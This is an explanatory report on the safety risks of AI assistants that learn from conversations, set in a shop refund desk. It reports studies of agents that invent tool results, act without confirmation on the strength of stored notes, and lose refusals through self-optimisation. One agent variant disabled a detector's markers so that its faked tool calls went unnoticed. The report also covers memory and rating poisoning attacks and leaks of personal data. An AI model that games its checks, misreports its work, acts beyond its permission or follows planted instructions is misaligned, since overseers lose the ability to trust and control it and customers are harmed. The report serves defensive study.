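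An agent that remembers earlier conversations might also be more likely to report success when a tool fails. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks with broken tools and counted how often they invented a result. Qwen3-Coder did so 19 times without memories of earlier tasks and 22 times with them, while GPT-4.1 did so 18 times without them and 21 times with them. These differences could easily be chance, but a refund desk could test for the same problem by making its payment tool fail.

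### Do newer models handle memory better?

In results from November 2026, recent models differed widely in how often they acted without asking the user. Liang and colleagues had agents do small computing chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received a high-stakes task whose records contained a reason to check with the user first. The table shows how often each model went ahead without asking in 100 everyday scenarios from areas such as housing, finance and care.

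| Acted without asking | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The agents' own notes usually did more harm than full transcripts, probably because summarizing a conversation leaves out the conditions attached to it. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But the transcripts raised the rate for every model too, so keeping the full context doesn't solve the problem.

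In one task, similar to a customer-service request, a user asks the agent to cancel a duplicate appointment. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two records and found that the appointments belonged to different people. With a note in memory that the user "prefers decisive action", it cancelled immediately in all ten runs, and the second person lost the last appointment before a deadline.

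Notes about feelings also affected later judgements. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness, and the agents saved this as a preference. When the agents later compared two poems, all five Claude models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's own, weaker poem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also missed 29% of users' wrong mathematical solutions, up from 22%. This supports Salesforce's advice not to build emotional profiles of customers. A note that a customer was upset in April could make the assistant less likely in June to correct her mistaken belief in a 60-day limit.

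Notes about skipping confirmation had little effect on Fable 5, but other notes did change its behavior. After users complained that lax feedback had hurt them, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%. So a newer model may handle one kind of memory well and another badly.

Selecting lessons for their usefulness doesn't make them safe either. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents refined stored procedures using feedback from harmless tasks, and the researchers kept the revisions that performed best on such tasks. Performance rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, but the agents also carried out more harmful requests. A shop that chose its notes by resolution rate alone would not notice a similar increase in harmful behavior.

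None of these tests involved real customers. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the notes shouldn't apply, and loaded each note automatically instead of searching for it among thousands. Their percentages therefore measure how models react to a misapplied note, but not how often a shop's assistant would retrieve one.

### What could make notes safer

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat memories as references rather than rules and to decide independently. When Shao and colleagues tried this, the average unsafe rate in the 40 hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent refused 66.9% of requests for malicious software, up from 54.4%, and solved as many ordinary problems as before. The sentence is worth adding, but it doesn't prevent most of the unsafe choices caused by memory, since the same models had made none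 without memory.

Another option is to store examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues added lessons from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memory. When these lessons recorded refusals, compliance with harmful requests rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused some needlessly. At the refund desk, a note such as "35 days since the order, refund refused" might describe a correct decision about a parcel that arrived the day after it was ordered. If the assistant retrieved that note for the kettle customer, who also ordered 35 days ago, it could refuse a valid claim.

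Better notes would record what justifies a lesson and where it applies. Liang and colleagues propose storing the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. They also suggest asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They didn't test either idea. For the kettle, a note could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Count the 30 days from delivery, not from the order |
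| Basis | Returns policy, version of 1 March |
| Source | Conversation of 5 April, checked by an employee |
| Applies to | Faulty goods with a recorded delivery date |
| Expires | When the policy changes, or after 90 days |

Labels alone may not help much. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, notes that the judge had rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. It would be safer for ordinary software to apply the labels before the model receives anything:

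M′(x) = the notes in M(x) that are in date, cite the current policy and match the order data

The model then receives M′(x) instead of M(x). This follows Chen and colleagues' distinction between permission to store something and "activation authority", which is permission for it to influence a later decision. The shop could keep the original kettle note as a record of what happened but prevent the model from using it in any refund decision. The software should also cap the number of notes it retrieves, given what Zhao and colleagues found about quantity.

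None of these experiments tested expiry dates for notes. Expiry dates would clearly help when a policy changes, because a note written under a 30-day limit is wrong once the limit is 14 days. They are less useful against a habit that keeps producing new notes. If each bad refund note leads to more than one new note of the same kind before it expires, the habit will continue after the original notes are gone. A note that draws on an earlier one should therefore keep the earlier note's expiry date instead of starting a new 90-day period.

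The most important change is to select lessons by policy instead of ratings. After each conversation, software can compare the decision with the order data and the written rules, and discard the lesson if the decision conflicts with either. It would discard a note about an undue refund even if the customer gave five stars, so the well-rated refund that preceded the collapse in Shao and colleagues' simulation would never have entered the memory. If the policy doesn't cover a case, an employee should decide whether to keep a lesson from it.

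This filter has the same blind spot as the payment rule, since the order data don't show how the lid cracked. It would also have passed all the harmless lessons that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe. The shop therefore still needs the $100 limit and the eligibility check in its payment software, whatever the notes contain. (Customers who plant false memories on purpose are the subject of a later section.)

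Lessons that follow from the policy and apply to every customer, such as "Count the 30 days from delivery", work better in the assistant's instructions than as notes. The assistant then doesn't depend on a search to find them, and an employee can check each lesson just once.

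## Changing the assistant's instructions or weights

An AI agent can edit the assistant's instructions and workflow without waiting for an employee. It drafts an edit, tests it and keeps it if the score rises. Retraining instead changes the model's weights.

### Edits that score better

The agent judges an edit only by its test. Suppose the refund desk's agent tries each edit on 100 past claims, 95 valid and 5 invalid. Under the current instructions, the assistant pays 85 of the valid claims and refuses all 5 invalid ones, which scores 90. The agent then adds "if in doubt, pay". The assistant now pays all 95 valid claims, but it also pays 4 of the invalid ones and refuses only 1. The score rises to 96, so the agent keeps the edit.

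Shao and colleagues ran a search of this kind on programming tasks using AFlow, a system that writes an agent's workflow as code and looks for better arrangements of the steps. AFlow started with a single step, in which the model Qwen2.5-72B writes an answer. Over 20 rounds, it changed the workflow and scored the results on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3% while the model's weights stayed frozen.

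That score did not cover harmful requests. Shao and colleagues then gave both the original and the optimised workflow 160 requests for malicious software. Refusals fell from 36.3% with the original to 5.6% with the optimised version, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow, which looked harmless, drafts three answers independently, and a final step, the ensemble, picks one. The ensemble is instructed to pick the most consistent answer, but Shao and colleagues found that it could favour a more detailed and more dangerous one. In their example, one draft only printed a message where the malware would contact its operator's server, but the ensemble chose another draft that contained the full communication code.

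If each of the three drafts independently refused 36.3% of requests, and the ensemble always selected code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three drafts did, or 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%. But drafts from one model tend to refuse the same requests, so the ensemble alone would probably have left more refusals than this estimate. Other wording in the new workflow may also have reduced refusals.

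A refund desk could have the same fault. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of approving an invalid claim, an assistant that picks the most accommodating of three drafts will pay 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of invalid claims, while one that goes with the majority will pay 2.8%. An employee comparing the two workflows would see only one sentence that differs.

Shao and colleagues added an instruction telling the ensemble to avoid unsafe answers, but this raised refusals only to 13.1%. They also point out that nobody can write such an instruction in advance, because the step that needs it doesn't exist until the search creates it. A shop can still prepare a set of invalid claims and test every new workflow on them.

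Agents can also write their own tools. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, agents did a harmless task, could save a tool from it, and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool was unsafe or because the agent used it carelessly. One agent built a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify the patients. Some systems leave no pause for checking tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, a programming agent that rewrites its tools while working on a task.

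### The variant that removed the evidence

A self-editing system can also raise its score by changing the evidence behind the score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a case in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version relies on tests. It keeps an archive of programming agents and repeatedly picks one, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change.

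In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agents. When its input got very long, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and they had all passed, when it had not run any. To catch this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text Claude wrote itself, Claude was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three programming tasks, and the best possible score was 2.

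One version scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing and Claude could go on inventing tool calls.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they saw more of this behaviour when they left it visible. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the check depended on records that the agent's own code produced. A quick review might also have missed the edit, because its comment, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like tidying up. An outside observer can't know whether the agent was trying to cheat, and a single run can't show how often such edits occur. Neither matters much for the design of a learning loop, since a search that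 keeps whatever scores best will keep an edit like this one regardless of its cause.

So a system must not be able to edit what measures it, and that covers the records as well as the scoring code. At the refund desk it would mean taking the evidence from places the assistant can't write to:

| What the shop measures | Evidence the assistant could alter | Evidence out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
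| Refunds paid | The assistant's summary of the chat | The payment software's log |
| Requests for a person | A tag that the assistant sets | The customer's own messages |
| Failed payments | Error reports passed on by the workflow | The bank's confirmation |

Salesforce cites the incident as a warning and recommends that agents with other goals check each proposed change. That would help only if those agents received the original records. In the marker case, they would have read the same cleaned-up log as the detector.

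Zhang and colleagues kept the outer procedure (the archive and the choice of which agent to modify) fixed. They suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. However, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the self-editing systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the modification procedure itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* notes that a safety check inside the editable part becomes one more thing to optimise. At the refund desk, this would apply to an eligibility check in the workflow, but not to one in the payment software.

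### What a weight update does

Training on live conversations begins with replies the assistant has already given. For each reply, the training system calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the reply's probability. These numbers together form the gradient, and the system moves the weights a small step along it:

θ′ = θ + η · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

In this formula, θ stands for the weights alone, x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and π(y | x) is the probability of that reply. A is positive if the feedback was better than expected and negative if it was worse, and η sets the size of the step. Each step makes well-received replies more likely and badly received ones less likely.

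Each weight affects many kinds of reply, so a training step that improves one kind can make another worse. For example, suppose a toy assistant has only two weights, a and b. It pays a claim with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = a + b for a valid claim and s = a for an invalid one. With a = −2 and b = 4, it pays 88% of valid claims and 12% of invalid ones. The shop then trains it only on conversations in which it paid a valid claim and the customer liked the result. Because a and b contribute equally to s for valid claims, each training step raises both by the same amount. When they reach a = −1 and b = 5, the assistant pays 98% of valid claims but also 27% of invalid ones, even though the training data contained no wrongful payments.

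When new training makes a model lose what it learned earlier, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the erosion of safety training to the same process, in which training on a new task changes weights that the safe behaviour learned earlier depends on.

### Safety lost in self-training

Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems, solves them and learns from whether the solutions run correctly. The models' mathematics and programming scores mostly rose, but the models became less safe.

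| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals to write malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not reported |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The first column is based on 400 requests, so the smallest drop is 18 answers and could be chance on its own. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because every model did worse on every safety test. The damage also built up gradually during training, unlike the sudden collapse in the memory simulation.

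Because the training problems contained nothing harmful, Shao and colleagues suspected that the pressure to perform was reducing safety. They tried training the smaller coding model another way, by having it imitate its own correct solutions. Only 52.25% of its answers were then safe, compared with 63.5% after the original method. This is one comparison on one model, but it gives a shop no reason to think that imitating only its best-rated chats would be safe.

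To repair the smaller general model, they trained it to prefer the safe answer in each of 1,000 pairs. Its rate of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 72% of the loss. The remaining gap to 64.0% is five answers out of 400, too few to tell whether the repair was incomplete. The severe losses were in refusals to write malicious software, which the reported repair doesn't cover. The repair also required outside data and human supervision, which a self-improving system is supposed to work without.

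The general models in this experiment were base models, which haven't been trained to be polite and cautious assistants. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, used models that had received this training. Three small ones, with 1 to 4 billion weights, refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training.

### Penalties, replay and add-on modules

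The simplest protection is a penalty for moving away from the old model. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, minimises

new-task error + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ measures how much the old behaviour depends on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy assistant, refusing invalid claims depends on a and not on b. A strong penalty therefore holds a at −2, while b can rise to 6. The assistant then pays 98% of valid claims and still only 12% of invalid ones.

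Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Dark experience replay (DER) stores old requests with the numerical scores that the safe model gave to possible answers, and trains the new model to keep its scores close to them. For the toy assistant, a stored invalid claim with its score of −2 would hold *a* in place. Another method, A-GEM, compares each training step with the stored examples and removes the part that would make the model worse on them, so that only *b* moves.

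Alssum and colleagues tried six such methods on three models of 2 to 7 billion weights, trained on school mathematics, sentiment classification and programming. All six kept the models safer than ordinary training did, and DER performed best, even when the new data included harmful examples. These models are small and old, but the ranking is plausible because DER replays examples of the behaviour the model is supposed to keep.

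*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that methods to prevent forgetting usually protect a model's skill at earlier tasks, not its safety. Alssum and colleagues avoid this problem by treating safety as the earlier task, but this requires safety examples. A shop that trains a downloaded model seldom has the developer's examples. It can write its own, including justified refusals, identity checks and handovers to staff, but these protect only the behaviour they cover.

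Liu and colleagues put the penalty on the model's internal activity instead. They looked for features, recurring patterns of activity inside the model, that contribute to refusals, and found them among fewer than 2% of all features. Switching these off in one model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, so they matter a great deal but don't account for everything. With a penalty for changing them, the three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and learned about as much as without it. The price was caution in the wrong places. The paper reports refusals of harmless requests only as "below 18%", and a shop that turned away anything like one customer in six would soon give up the method. (It also gives two different values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8, so the trade-off is hard to pin down.)

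Small add-on modules limit the change in another way. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of width 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The shop can detach the add-on and get the old model back exactly. But while attached, it can do the same damage as full training. An add-on that adds 1 to both of the toy assistant's weights leads to the same 27% of wrongful payments. Alssum and colleagues also cite earlier work in which malicious training through LoRA broke a model's safety.

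### Live weight updates compared with examples

The best case for updating weights in service comes from Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, short for continual learning as a service. While an agent handles conversations, their software stores each one with its score. A training program running alongside draws random batches from the store, updates a LoRA add-on and loads it into the running agent. It can use each conversation several times before discarding it. (This form of replay serves to learn faster from recent conversations, not to preserve old safety lessons.)

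Fallah and colleagues compared weight updates with in-context learning, in which the weights stay frozen and the model's input includes examples from earlier scenarios. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-8B, had to obey several complicated rules while another model tried over several turns to make it break them, much like a customer arguing with a refund desk. The other model adapted as the agent improved. The task included 100 scenarios in five groups.

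| | Rules kept in groups still to come | Loss on earlier groups | Rules kept in all groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, best method | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |
| Weight updates, other two methods | 37.0% and 37.6% | 8.3 and 5.4 points | 43.9% and 49.0% |

The 61.2% matters most because it comes from scenarios the agent hadn't yet trained on. A gap of more than 30 points over nine trials isn't due to chance. But the examples were a weak baseline, since the agent did slightly worse with them than with no learning at all. Fallah and colleagues didn't test edited instructions or carefully selected notes, and a larger model might make better use of examples.

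The training signal was also unusually good because a program checked whether the agent had kept the rules. A shop that trained on customer ratings would reward the agent for giving in to customers. The results were sensitive to how long the system kept old conversations. With one training method, performance improved when conversations were discarded after up to 25 updates, but collapsed when they were kept for 50.

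This doesn't contradict the self-training results. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting between groups of similar scenarios, but didn't check whether the agent still refused harmful requests of other kinds. Shao and colleagues' models had stopped refusing such requests.

### Should the weights stay frozen?

Besides visibility and reversibility, Salesforce has a commercial reason for freezing the weights, because a company rents its model but owns what it builds around it. Improvements written as text or code can survive a change of model, whereas a LoRA add-on fits only the model it was trained on. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that code improvements carry over. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent's code, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its success rate was 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent on the same model.

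People can read every change, but that doesn't reveal what the assistant will do with it. AFlow's workflow and the edit that removed the markers were both open to inspection, and both looked innocent. Freezing the weights doesn't preserve the behaviour of the system around the model either. Both systems had frozen weights, and so did Qwen2.5-72B when Shao and colleagues gave it a memory instead of a new workflow, yet its refusals to write malicious software fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

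Reversibility is a better argument for changing instructions rather than weights, though people tend to overstate it. A company can precisely undo a change to the weights by restoring a saved copy or removing a detachable add-on, although *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* asserts that nobody can. But removing one bad lesson from the weights while keeping the thousand good ones from the same week remains impractical, whereas an employee can delete one line of instructions. Salesforce's argument about speed is weaker because it assumes that retraining takes days, and Cursor's cycle takes about five hours.

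Other researchers claim that weight training brings gains that text can't. The *CLaaS* result is some evidence for this, and Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) provide more in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They trained a model on competition mathematics while also evolving its instructions. On harder problems it succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 38.8% after weight training alone, and the combination also beat evolving the instructions alone. They think facts and rules fit naturally in the text, and skills in the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) similarly concludes that weight training can improve how agents use stored experience.

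All of this favours updating the weights as well as the instructions, but only where a program can check the answers. Much of what a refund desk needs to learn, such as counting the 30 days from delivery, is a rule that fits in a sentence. Training might help with a skill such as staying polite but firm with a customer who insists on a 60-day limit, but nobody has yet shown that this training has to happen live. It is probably sensible for a shop to let lessons from conversations change the instructions, and to change the weights only in scheduled releases, which the developer trains offline and tests against old safety examples.

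### Could learning change the assistant's goals?

The failures described so far are all changes in behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning while in use could also change what a system is trying to achieve, and describes three ways this could happen.

The most straightforward risk is that the work itself determines which behavior is rewarded. A developer can choose training situations that reward honesty, but an assistant that learns in service is rewarded for whatever succeeds on the job. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. A refund assistant that learns from ratings is an obvious candidate for this problem. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a model refunded an order after a question about exchanges. They call this "goal drift", but the prompt had defined success as a high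 satisfaction score, so the model was pursuing the bad goal it had been given.

The second route is reflection. An agent may notice that two of its goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, conflict, and resolve this by ranking one above the other. An agent that learns can keep that conclusion after the conversation ends, when an agent without memory would lose it. The post gives reasons to expect this but no experiment, and notes that several other researchers disagree. At a refund desk, the nearest equivalent would be a stored note that satisfaction matters more than policy, which an employee could at least find and delete.

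Goals might also spread from one copy of an agent to another through shared memory. As evidence, the post cites some chatbots that have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the same persona elsewhere. People did the copying in those cases, but with a shared pool of notes they wouldn't need to. Shared notes could certainly spread a refund habit without yet giving the copies a shared goal.

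For a narrow service assistant, there is decent evidence that learning can produce bad habits, but none so far that it produces new goals. Goals also have little room to develop, because conversations are short, the assistant has only a few tools, and outside software enforces spending limits. The post suggests that bounded, readable learning may be enough for most jobs, while work such as cancer research may require unbounded weight updates.

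A shop could still test whether an assistant that has become too generous has learned a habit or a goal. An assistant with a goal will look for other ways to reach it when its usual method is blocked. The tester takes a copy of the assistant, turns off its access to refunds and gives it a hundred invalid claims. If it has only picked up a habit, it should say that it can't pay, or try the refund command and fail. If it instead offers vouchers, sends replacements nobody asked for or coaches customers on how to word their next claim, the shop would have reason to take that copy out of service and find out what it had learned.

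## Hostile customers and leaks between customers

Some customers will deliberately mislead the assistant, which nobody did in the failures described so far. If the assistant uses what it learns from one customer with others, what a hostile customer teaches it can affect everyone it serves, and one customer's personal details can appear in another's conversation.

### How a trick outlasts the conversation

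Suppose a customer whose 30-day refund period has ended tells the refund desk's assistant that the shop has extended it to 60 days, and the assistant accepts the claim. If the assistant keeps the claim only for that chat, the next person who wants a late refund has to deceive it again. But if it saves "refund period is now 60 days" to a memory shared by all customers, it will repeat the false rule to people who never tried to deceive it. The eligibility check in the payment software can block the late refunds, but it can't stop the assistant from promising them.

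Tricks can also spread when the assistant doesn't learn from conversations. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that on 31 May 2026, instructions circulated on Telegram for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords, and hijackers defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta said that it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day. Neither report suggests that the assistant had learned the trick. The attackers had to repeat it for each account, but an assistant that learned from its conversations could have made that unnecessary.

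*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* examined how well planted instructions survive in Hermes, an open-source agent designed to modify itself. All 40 test attacks outlasted the session in which they arrived, despite the agent's built-in security scanner.

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, although it's unclear how much Tay learned. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Those users may only have got Tay to repeat their words, but eWeek reports that it went on to produce offensive posts of its own. Tay's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, said that it would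 get smarter the more people chatted with it. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* states that Tay used people's replies to refine its model, but none of these accounts shows what changed inside the system.

### False lessons through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone. Their simulated attacker could only write messages and rate the replies. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones. In one test, 200 of 2,000 ratings favoured a false claim about an invented animal. The model chose that claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

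Honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a piece of false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of false ratings, not their share. Hillel and colleagues suspect that false ratings all move the model's weights in the same direction, and that ordinary ratings don't cancel this effect because they concern other things. If so, having more honest customers would not make a shop much safer.

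The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words, as a service assistant does. In tests with up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them false, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues infer that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. By that reasoning, an abuser would find it harder to teach the refund desk an invented policy than to make it more generous.

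The models had about 7 billion weights, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the experiment lacked. A second training method had a smaller effect, with false content in 5% of open-ended answers.

### False lessons through memory

An attacker can plant a false memory in an agent even if the model is never retrained. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to attack, and that existing defences against malicious instructions don't cover these attacks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) compared five memory systems on 155 multi-session tasks. All five were vulnerable, but the effect on the agent's later actions varied widely.

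Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, who introduced the MURMUR test framework in 2025, attacked popular agents that several people use together. One user's ordinary-looking messages stayed in the shared record and later made the agent do what that user wanted while it was working for someone else.

Businesses have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants that people use. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make people's personal assistants remember the company as a trusted source. These were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, and their success varied between assistants and over time. A manufacturer could have a similar motive to plant complaints about a rival's kettle in a refund desk's AI, although that is a different target from a personal assistant.

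### Personal details in someone else's conversation

Suppose a customer can't open her kettle, and the assistant notes: "Customer at 14 Mill Lane has arthritis, couldn't open the lid, exchanged for a lighter model." The lesson for other customers is that the lid is stiff. If the whole note goes into the shared pool, the assistant may tell a neighbour who asks about the same kettle that a woman down the road with arthritis couldn't open hers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) attributes such leaks to agents saving whatever helps with the task, with no means of telling what is safe to share.

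Ordinary software faults can have the same result. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that condensed conversations into short facts but saved them without the owner's label, which made them available to everyone. The developers caught the fault before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an agent could read another group's entry if it had the entry's identifier. The developers closed that gap in May 2026. A shop therefore has to check every route into the memory, including those its assistant doesn't normally use.

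Records that are harmless on their own can also reveal something private when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this with details such as a service, a site and a date. At the shop, an exchange for a lighter kettle and an order for wrist supports could suggest that a customer has arthritis, even if they never mention it.

Memory can increase disclosure even when each customer's memory is kept separate. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent repeats or assumes something personal, the user's reply confirms it, and the stored profile grows. In experiments in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), agents with memory leaked more than agents without it. Instructing the agents how to reply reduced leakage to roughly the level without memory and kept most of the quality improvement from memory.

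The clearest public leak came from Iruda, a South Korean companion chatbot. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, its maker, ScatterLab, trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda also picked its replies from a database of 100 million real messages. Kim (2021) reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that it gave out people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. Iruda was not a service assistant learning from its own customers, since the messages came from ScatterLab's other apps, but it failed in the same way, by repeating people's words to strangers.

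Stored conversations can also leak without the assistant learning from them. Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company, left nearly 3.7 million customer-service records in unsecured databases, according to SC Media's *Misconfigured AI bot databases leak millions of Sears Home Services customer records*. Black Hills Information Security's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* reports that the records included names, addresses and phone numbers. If a company keeps more conversations for its assistant to learn from, such a mistake can expose more customer data.

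None of these incidents involves a customer-service assistant that learned one customer's secret and revealed it to another. This is weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because few people have looked for them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of long-term memory in commercial agents, found no earlier work of its kind.

### Deleting a memory and removing it from the weights

If the customer from Mill Lane asks the shop to forget her, it can delete her notes. *MemLeak* (2026) compared deleting facts with only stopping a system from saying them. With text-only profiles, almost no facts leaked after deletion, whereas 17% leaked after suppression. Deletion is harder with images, because a system can work out a deleted fact from a picture it has kept. In 26 of 36 such leaks, the evidence was in the image rather than the remaining text. A photo of the cracked lid might show an envelope with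 her address on it, so deleting only her notes isn't enough.

Removing her data from the weights is much harder, as is removing any single lesson. The shop could restore a copy saved before she wrote and repeat all later training without her data. If she wrote 30 days ago and the assistant had a new version every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, the shop would have to repeat 144 updates (30 × 24 / 5). Even then, traces of her data could remain in other customers' conversations from those 30 days, because those customers were responding to versions that had learned from her. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet certify that data has been withdrawn from the weights of an agent that keeps learning, or that everything derived from a memory has been cleaned up. It is more practical to keep personal details out of the training data.

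### Separate memories and shared lessons

The most direct protection against leaks is a separate memory for each customer. In an experiment with invented users described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the leaks came from searches of a common pool. Splitting the pool, filtering it by owner or checking the owner of each result all blocked this route. The software, not the model, should decide whose memory is open. In symbols, a search is

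R(q, Pᵤ)

where q is the query, u is the customer who has logged in, and Pᵤ is that customer's memory. The model may choose q but never u.

Full separation between customers stops the assistant from using one customer's case to help the next. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this loss with 20 simulated users whose agents navigated websites. Agents could share procedures but not personal preferences. When a user's own history contained nothing from the website, sharing raised the share of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points. The gain was 1.3 points when the user's history covered about half of the cases, and it disappeared when the history covered almost all of them. A refund desk would probably be close to the first case, because most people seldom contact a shop and would have little history of their own.

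A shop can make the same division by putting general lessons, such as "check the delivery date before refusing", in the shared pool and keeping each customer's address, illnesses and preferences in that customer's own record. Provenance labels, which record where a lesson came from, let the shop trace and delete bad lessons, but they don't prevent misuse. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, some agents applied them to the wrong person despite clear labels and instructions not to.

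An employee could review every lesson before it enters the shared pool, but this takes time and slows learning. Automatic filters also slow learning. When Hu and colleagues raised the threshold for admitting an experience from half-correct to almost perfect, agents with separate memories scored about 2.6 points lower because they had fewer lessons to draw on. But quality matters more when agents share lessons. Replacing human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts lowered scores by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 without.

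### How many customers it should take

A cap limits how much one account can teach the assistant. The simplest version gives each account one vote per lesson and requires votes from k separate verified accounts before the assistant learns it. With k = 50, an abuser with one account can't teach the assistant anything on his own. This also delays true lessons. If r new customers report a problem each week, the assistant learns of it after about k/r weeks.

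| Accounts required | Common fault, 25 reports a week | Rare fault, 2 reports a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 days | 2.5 weeks |
| 50 | 2 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 500 | 20 weeks | Almost 5 years |

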